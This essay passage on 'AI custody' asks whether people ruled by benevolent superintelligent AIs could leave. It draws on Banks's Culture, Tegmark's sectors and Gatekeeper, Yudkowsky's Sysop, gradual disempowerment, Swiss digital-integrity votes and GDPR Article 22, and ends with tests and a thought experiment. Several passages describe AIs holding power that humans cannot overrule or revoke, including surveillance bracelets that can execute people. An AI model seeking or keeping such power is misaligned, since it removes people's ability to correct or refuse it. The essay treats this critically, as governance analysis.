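Kindness could also give a Mind a reason to close the way out. A Mind that cared only about people's welfare would have kept Linter in the Culture, where no mugger could have killed him. It might also hold one person for the sake of others. Bader imagines a community that cannot survive without one member, who would rather live elsewhere. An authority that tries to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible has a reason to make him stay, because this gives everyone else the life they want, even though it leaves him worse off. Banks's claim that the Culture can prove statistically that interfering is right suggests that the Minds take such calculations seriously. Emigrants depend on a Mind's willingness to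 let people make choices it thinks are bad, and a Mind could be very kind without that willingness.

Banks doesn't mention letting humans leave among the things the Culture designs its AIs to want. The Minds may have learned to value it, or their designers may have included it without Banks saying so.

Nozick thought that if people could set up a framework that nobody could ever make compulsory, they should do it. The Minds are in a better position to try than any human founder, because they design their own successors. They could build Minds unable to hold a person against her will, which would be closer to a guarantee than a long record of Minds never wanting to hold anyone. But the next generation of designers could leave out this limit, and no human could stop them.

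## What a right to leave would require of real AI custody

Nobody yet lives as the Culture's humans do, but several writers on advanced AI have imagined *AI custody*, in which AI systems provide for and protect people who cannot overrule them. Some of their designs include a way to leave. Legislators and voters have so far dealt with a more limited kind of leaving, such as renewing a permit at a counter instead of on a website.

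### Designs that include a way out

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a superintelligent AI that runs the Earth as a benevolent dictator and has ended poverty and disease. It has divided the planet into sectors for people with different tastes. A devout family can live where the AI strictly enforces the rules of their religion, and someone who wants to live off the land can do so without fearing famine. Hypersonic transport makes moving easy, so people can study physics in one sector all week and party in another on weekends. Every child learns that other sectors exist and that they may move to them.

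Nobody in any sector may harm anyone else, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence. Everybody wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, sedate or execute them. A person who breaks one of a sector's own rules can usually choose permanent banishment instead of the punishment. In Tegmark's example, two women who fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality can avoid jail by leaving, but they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too.

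Moving between these sectors lets people escape bad local rules but not the AI. Even residents of the Libertarian Sector, who are proud of having no local rules, must obey the universal ones. Tegmark adds that some people wish humans could shape their own society but keep the wish to themselves, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Culture citizens are in a similar position, since they can move to any Orbital but will find a Hub on nearly all of them, though they can complain about it openly.

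In another of Tegmark's scenarios, no single AI rules. Humans and machines share the planet under property rights, and some zones are for humans only. This is closer to a real refuge because the people there own the land and can keep machines out. They are safe as long as the machines respect property rights and the humans don't sell the land.

Yudkowsky described a way out in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a technical proposal. He thought that a friendly superintelligence would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the whole Solar System. It would let every living person choose between uploading their mind into a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System (the world had about six billion people at the time), and staying on Earth, perhaps only while they thought it over. He borrowed the word "pedestrians" for people who would keep to human limits and twentieth-century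 technology. Pedestrians are slow, he wrote, but you "can't just run them over" because they have rights.

He also suggested a test for whether the pedestrians should get the Earth. It seems fair to let them have it if the fraction of humanity that stays is at least as large as the Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is about three millionths, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough. Nearly all of the mass is in the Sun, though, and a critic might want to count only the planets. The pedestrians would then need about 13 million people, which is still only one person in 450. Either way, the offer is generous, and much better than losing access to the Culture's technology when leaving.

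The pedestrians would still live with the Sysop, which Yudkowsky expected to keep a presence on Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there". It would stop anyone from enslaving the other residents, or from creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. For a man who hated the idea of a Sysop, it might become transparent. He could do as he liked with any matter he owned, but would get an error message if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. That power is much narrower than Contact's, which can interfere whenever it sees fit. But the Sysop would decide what counts as an error, and the man could not appeal to anyone else.

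Yudkowsky wrote that a friendly AI would set up several independent civilisations instead of a Sysop if it concluded that no single entity could be trusted with so much power. In *Amputation of Destiny* he later argued that people of human intelligence need superhuman minds "off their playing field" while they make a destiny for themselves. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), by a blogger who heard him describe the Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001, contrasts that talk with his current campaign for a global ban on superintelligence.

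### Whether an opt-out would last

Both writers assume that people who opt out at the beginning can stay out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although they write about society as a whole and not people who leave it. They argue that humans could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power.

The argument's premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers need writers and readers. AI could become a cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of these roles. A company that refuses the substitute loses business to one that accepts it, and a government that refuses it falls behind its rivals. As institutions come to need people less, people lose their means of influencing them, even if nobody intends this. The losses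 also reinforce one another, because whoever controls the economy can influence laws and opinions, which can then speed up the change.

People who opt out of AI still have to compete with those who use it. Suppose that a settlement without AI begins with a hundredth of the income of a neighbouring city, and that its economy grows by 2 per cent a year while the city's grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years the settlement is 2.7 times as rich as it was, which may satisfy its people, but the city is 117 times as rich. The settlement's income is now about 1/4,400 of the city's, so it can no longer outbid the city for anything scarce.

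The obvious example is land, the only thing humans own that machines want to buy in Tegmark's world of property rights. He describes how the human-only zones might shrink even if every machine obeyed the law. Highly persuasive AIs could encourage people to campaign for the right to sell land, and even someone who hates machines might sell a field to save a sick child. If the settlers sold 1 per cent of their remaining land each year, half of it would be gone within seventy years. Falling birth rates could also empty the zones without any action by the machines.

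The Amish are some evidence against this pessimism. They have gone without much modern technology beside a far richer economy, and there are now more than 400,000 of them, so a group can fall far behind its neighbours in income and still flourish. But the Amish sell things their neighbours want, whereas a settlement beside an AI economy might have nothing to sell except its land. The Amish also live in a country whose courts have sometimes ruled in their favour.

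A different reply is that people could use AI to keep their institutions under control. In the comments on Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, one reader saw no fundamental reason why the most capable AI could not strengthen democratic institutions, with a system of governance built around it. Institutions would then serve people because people controlled them, even if no one needed human labour. This seems possible, and it would deal with the cause of the problem. But voters would have to secure that control while governments still depended on them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence weakens a little with each sensible decision to use AI.

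Another reader in the same discussion thought disempowerment was effectively inevitable, and that rule by the kindest possible machines would therefore be a great outcome. Someone who believes this should care more about the right to leave, since it would be the only choice people still had about their rulers.

A refuge needs protection from its neighbours, and also from land sales by its own residents in bad years. A trust could hold the land and forbid its sale. That alone would be harsh on the parent with the sick child, so the city would also have to treat the child without asking for a field in return.

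Dario Amodei worried in *Machines of Loving Grace* about a related "opt-out problem", in which people who refuse the benefits of AI could fall further behind and become an underclass. He thought it wrong to coerce them and hoped that better public understanding of science would help. His concern was for people who refuse out of ignorance or mistrust. A good opt-out would also have to serve people who understand the benefits and still don't want a machine in charge.

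### Rights to refuse a machine

In June 2023, 94.21 per cent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved adding a right to "digital integrity" to the cantonal constitution. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024. Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* reports that the majority there was also above 90 per cent, which is rare in Swiss votes. The idea came from Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party, who wanted the law to treat misuse of someone's data as harm to them as a person, not just as the owner of the data.

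Both versions include a right to an offline life, which guarantees that state services can never become entirely digital. A man in Geneva who dislikes computers can therefore insist on filling in a paper form or being served at a counter. But the right doesn't change how the state reaches its decisions, so he can't insist that the clerk who serves him or the official who decides his case work without computers.

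It is hard to tell how much the right has achieved. Geneva already had a directive that public services should be available both online and offline, so the vote mainly gave an existing rule a higher status. Alexander Barclay, the canton's delegate for digital policy, expects judges to work out the details over time. One of the canton's priorities for online government is to move its services online faster. It could still keep counters open, but this priority suggests that the investment will go to online services.

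The counter may also have few users. According to the City of Geneva's *D-Tox 2026* (2026), 99 per cent of people in Switzerland are active internet users, and they spend an average of five and a half hours a day online. If a counter costs 500,000 francs a year and handles 50,000 visits, each visit costs 10 francs. If it handles 500, each costs 1,000 francs, and somebody will propose closing it. A constitutional right is useful then, because an ordinary budget committee can't abolish it.

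Campaigners in Zurich asked for more than a right to an offline life. According to Swissinfo, their initiative would also have protected people from being judged by machines and from having their behaviour monitored and studied. The parliamentary committee that examined it unanimously opposed it, according to Kantonsrat Zürich's *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), but most members backed a counterproposal that took up some of the demands. The Green Liberals also supported the counterproposal, and in GLP Kanton Zürich's *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025) they favour "digital first" in public administration as long as people can always get state services without a computer.

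On 30 November 2025, Zurich's voters rejected both the initiative and the milder counterproposal, according to the official record, Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025). Because the counterproposal failed too, the initiative's stronger demands, such as freedom from machine judgement, can't fully explain the result. The authorities had warned that keeping all services available in two forms would be expensive, and a member of the federal parliament had dismissed a national version of the right as "more symbolic than useful".

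Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side of the story and contest the result.

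The main problem has been the word "solely", which lets an organisation escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Courts have limited this tactic. In April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of the decisions was hardly more than symbolic. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

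Article 22 of the GDPR gives people recourse to a court that can overrule the machine's owner, which nobody in the Culture has. But the right to a human decision works only while there are people who can make that decision. If no human in a bank has assessed a loan for thirty years, the employee assigned to an applicant who demands a human decision won't know how to make one and will rely on the software.

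### What the developers say

None of these laws concerns an AI that governs, and AI developers disagree about whether there should ever be one. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the present stage of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to help, but it should not use deceit or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about granting AIs forms of power that people could not later take back, and says it wants to avoid doing so for now where possible.

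In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether humans should hand decision-making power to AI. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand such power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

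Amodei's distinction is clear enough for one car but less clear for a city that gives AI the job of running the buses, then the water supply, then the hospitals, then housing allocation. Each is a task, and an elected council may approve every one. After the last handover, the council may be unable to reverse any of them because people no longer know how to do the work. People could therefore end up in AI custody without having voted for it, and without anyone having thought about how they might leave.

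A commitment to human oversight would help prevent this if it were kept. But training an AI to accept correction shapes its character, so people would still depend on that character, as the Culture's humans depend on the character of the Minds. It also matters who oversees the AI, since oversight by a company in another country may give a resident of the city no more say than she had before.

### Seven tests

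The failures described so far, in Banks's novels and outside them, suggest what a real right to leave would have to include. Any arrangement for AI custody can be put to these tests:

1. Leavers have somewhere to live where life is tolerable and where the custodian does not rule.
2. They have the means to get there and set themselves up, even if they own nothing.
3. They can come back, without punishment and without having to prove that leaving was a mistake.
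4. They can go in groups large enough to form a society, and the offer still holds if many people accept it.
5. Children on both sides learn about the other way of life and can choose it when they grow up.
6. Somebody other than the custodian guarantees all this and has the power to enforce it.
7. The people who stay have a way to end the custody itself.

Unlike the others, the last test is about voice. It belongs on the list because having somewhere else to live doesn't help people who stay for the sake of a sick parent. The two best-developed designs get mixed results on the tests.

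| Test | Tegmark's sectors | Yudkowsky's Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable life outside the custodian's rule | Tolerable, but the AI rules everywhere | Probably tolerable, under a light form of the same rule |
| Means | Yes, with free and fast transport | No journey needed |
| Return | Yes, except after banishment | People may stay to think it over; no later change of mind discussed |
| Groups | Yes | Yes, possibly with a whole planet |
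| Children | Yes, all learn that they may move | Not discussed |
| Separate guarantor | No | No |
| An end to custody | No | Only if the AI decides that a Sysop was a bad idea |

Both designs do well on the tests that require only land and effort from the AI, and badly on those that would require it to give up power. This is to be expected, because both assume the AI is good, and if it is, a separate guarantor looks unnecessary.

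### A city of one million

Suppose an AI runs a city of a million people. It manages the water, hospitals, police and schools very well, and nobody can overrule it. Ten thousand residents, including 2,000 children, want to leave and live under a council they elect themselves. The AI has no objection and offers them an empty valley a hundred kilometres away.

The valley has good soil and a river, but the leavers also need doctors. Rich countries today have three or four for every thousand people, so a settlement of this size would want at least thirty. If the AI has treated everyone in the city for a generation, the leavers may include no doctors, and training a surgeon takes about ten years. They could prepare for years before they go, or depend at first on a clinic that the AI runs. The clinic would be a sensible compromise if the settlement could gradually take it over, and if another city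 would treat its patients if the AI closed it before then.

Money raises the same problem of dependence. Suppose the city's common wealth pays each resident 30,000 dollars a year. If the AI kept paying this to the leavers, they would receive 300 million dollars a year in total, and the AI could cut it off whenever the council displeased it. Handing over the capital would be safer. At a return of 3 per cent, 30,000 dollars a year requires a million dollars of capital, so the leavers' share would be ten billion dollars. The people who stay would lose nothing, since the capital behind their own payments would remain in the city.

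Capital also makes it easier to let people return. Without it, the city might complain that people leave to enjoy their independence while they are young and come back when their health fails. If each person's share moves with them, a woman who returns at seventy brings a million dollars back to the city. The settlement has more reason to worry, because it loses both her and her share. If too many people leave at once, those who remain may be unable to keep the school open. The council would be tempted to stop people from taking their shares with them, and the guarantor would have to stop the council, just as it would have to stop the AI.

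The valley was sized for 10,000 people. If 100,000 then ask to follow, most of them will be unable to leave, like people in a locked room after one of them has used the key. The city would pass the fourth test only if it were required to find land in proportion to demand. The settlers will also disagree among themselves. After a few years, three hundred of them may decide that the elected council is tyrannical, and they will need a way out as much as the founders did.

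Most of the 2,000 children will have had no real choice about going. The settlement should teach them enough about the city, and enough of what people learn there, that they could live in it at eighteen. The city's schools should be equally fair to the settlement and not describe it only in terms of deaths that medicine could have prevented. Medical care is a harder problem, because with 2,000 children the settlement can expect a case of childhood cancer about every three years. Adults may refuse the city's treatment for themselves, but refusing it for a six-year-old would be hard to defend. The city would have to offer the treatment, and the parents would probably have to accept it.

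Some parents will disagree about leaving. If a father wants to take his daughter to the valley and her mother wants to keep her in the city, the city's family court would decide, and at present the AI runs that court. Even a scrupulously fair AI should not hear the case, because it would be judging whether a child is better off under its own care.

The natural guarantor would be a court outside the city, run by people, with judges whom both the settlement and the city helped to choose. It could hold the ten billion dollars in trust and keep its own aircraft, so that residents could leave without needing the AI's permission or its buses. Nozick left open what would control such a guarantor. One answer is to limit its powers to releasing money and people, so that it cannot govern either place.

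The guarantor's independence depends on what lies outside the city. If the neighbouring cities' AI custodians are copies of the same system, an appeal from one to another is worth little, because the second would probably decide as the first did. The same goes for an appeal to a human court whose clerks, researchers and bodyguards are all copies of the custodian. The Culture's Minds at least have different characters and sometimes quarrel.

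The city has passed or could pass most of the tests, but 990,000 people still live in it. It could let them vote every ten years on whether to end the custody. The vote would be useless if ending custody meant that the taps ran dry the next morning, so the city would need people with practice in running a waterworks. If the city has twenty departments and each takes 200 people to run in an emergency, 4,000 people, or 0.4 per cent of the population, would have to keep up skills that the AI makes unnecessary. They might practise by running the departments for one month a year. The service would be a little worse that month, but the city would remain able to refuse the AI during the other eleven.

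A commenter on thezvi thinks people must either effectively do without superintelligence, leave themselves many back doors, which will make the system dysfunctional, or let an AI veto dangerous decisions, which makes it the sovereign. This is a serious objection to letting people override the AI from day to day. A faction could seize the override, or a foolish majority could use it to expel a minority that the AI was protecting. The objection has less force against a slow procedure, such as two votes held a year apart followed by a handover of one department at a time, because a mob could do little with a process that takes three years.

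A vote to end AI custody would also give more people a reason to leave. If 400,000 adults vote to end custody and 350,000 vote to keep it, the minority will lose the only government they trust. They should have the same right to a valley governed by the AI as the first 10,000 leavers had to a valley without it.

### Leavers who build dangerous AI

Some leavers may want to build an AI of their own, and a dangerous enough AI would threaten everyone, including people outside their settlement. The custodian could prevent this by watching the settlement, but then the settlers would still be living under its supervision. This is the hardest problem for a right to leave, because the reason for watching people is good and applies most strongly where they are most free.

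Yudkowsky argued for watching by comparing new communities to cards drawn from a pack. Suppose that each new superintelligence founds its own community. Most of the communities are decent, but if new ones keep forming, sooner or later one will be the ace of spades, an aggressor that swallows everyone without perfect defences. Perfect defences would not be a good solution either, since a community that had them could torture its own members and no one outside could rescue them.

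The case for supervising settlements depends on how many there are. Suppose that an unsupervised settlement has one chance in 100,000 each year of building an AI that could overpower everyone else. For a single settlement, the chance over a century is about one in a thousand, and people might reasonably accept that for the sake of freedom. With a thousand settlements, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 63 per cent. A right to leave that works well will produce many settlements, which strengthens the case for supervising them.

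The lightest supervision anyone has proposed is Tegmark's "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another one. People would be much freer than in his sectors, because the Gatekeeper would not otherwise interfere in how they lived, worshipped or voted. But it would have to be able to see into any building where somebody might be working on AI, and be stronger than anyone who resisted. People who object to domination would point out that its restraint depends on its goal, and that people could not correct it if it decided more interference was necessary.

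Controlling materials might be less intrusive than watching people. Training a powerful AI takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count chips and read meters without entering anyone's home. A settlement of farmers would hardly notice the inspections. But Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that better computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI, until any good programmer with enough computing power may be able to do it. If he was right, inspectors will have to check smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers.

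It would also matter who appointed the inspectors. If the custodian did, the settlers would have only partly left the city. If the settlement and the city appointed them jointly, with a published list of forbidden activities and a court to hear complaints, the arrangement would be closer to a nuclear weapons treaty, under which countries accept inspections of their reactors but remain independent.

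Under a fair treaty, the inspectors would visit the city too. It has far more chips than the valley, and its AI may be designing a successor more dangerous than anything 10,000 settlers could produce. Inspecting only the settlers would mean trusting the custodian, and many of them will have left because they did not want to do that. Even with inspections on both sides, enforcement would be unequal. The AI could shut down a forbidden project in the valley within the hour, but if inspectors reported one in the city, the settlers would have to hope that some other power was able and willing to act.

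People who left to get away from AI can easily accept a ban on powerful AI, since inspections are all they have to put up with. The ban is much harder on people who left because they wanted an AI that answers to them. The treaty might allow them weaker systems, good enough to run a hospital but not to threaten the city. That would leave them with no way to defend themselves if the city became a threat.
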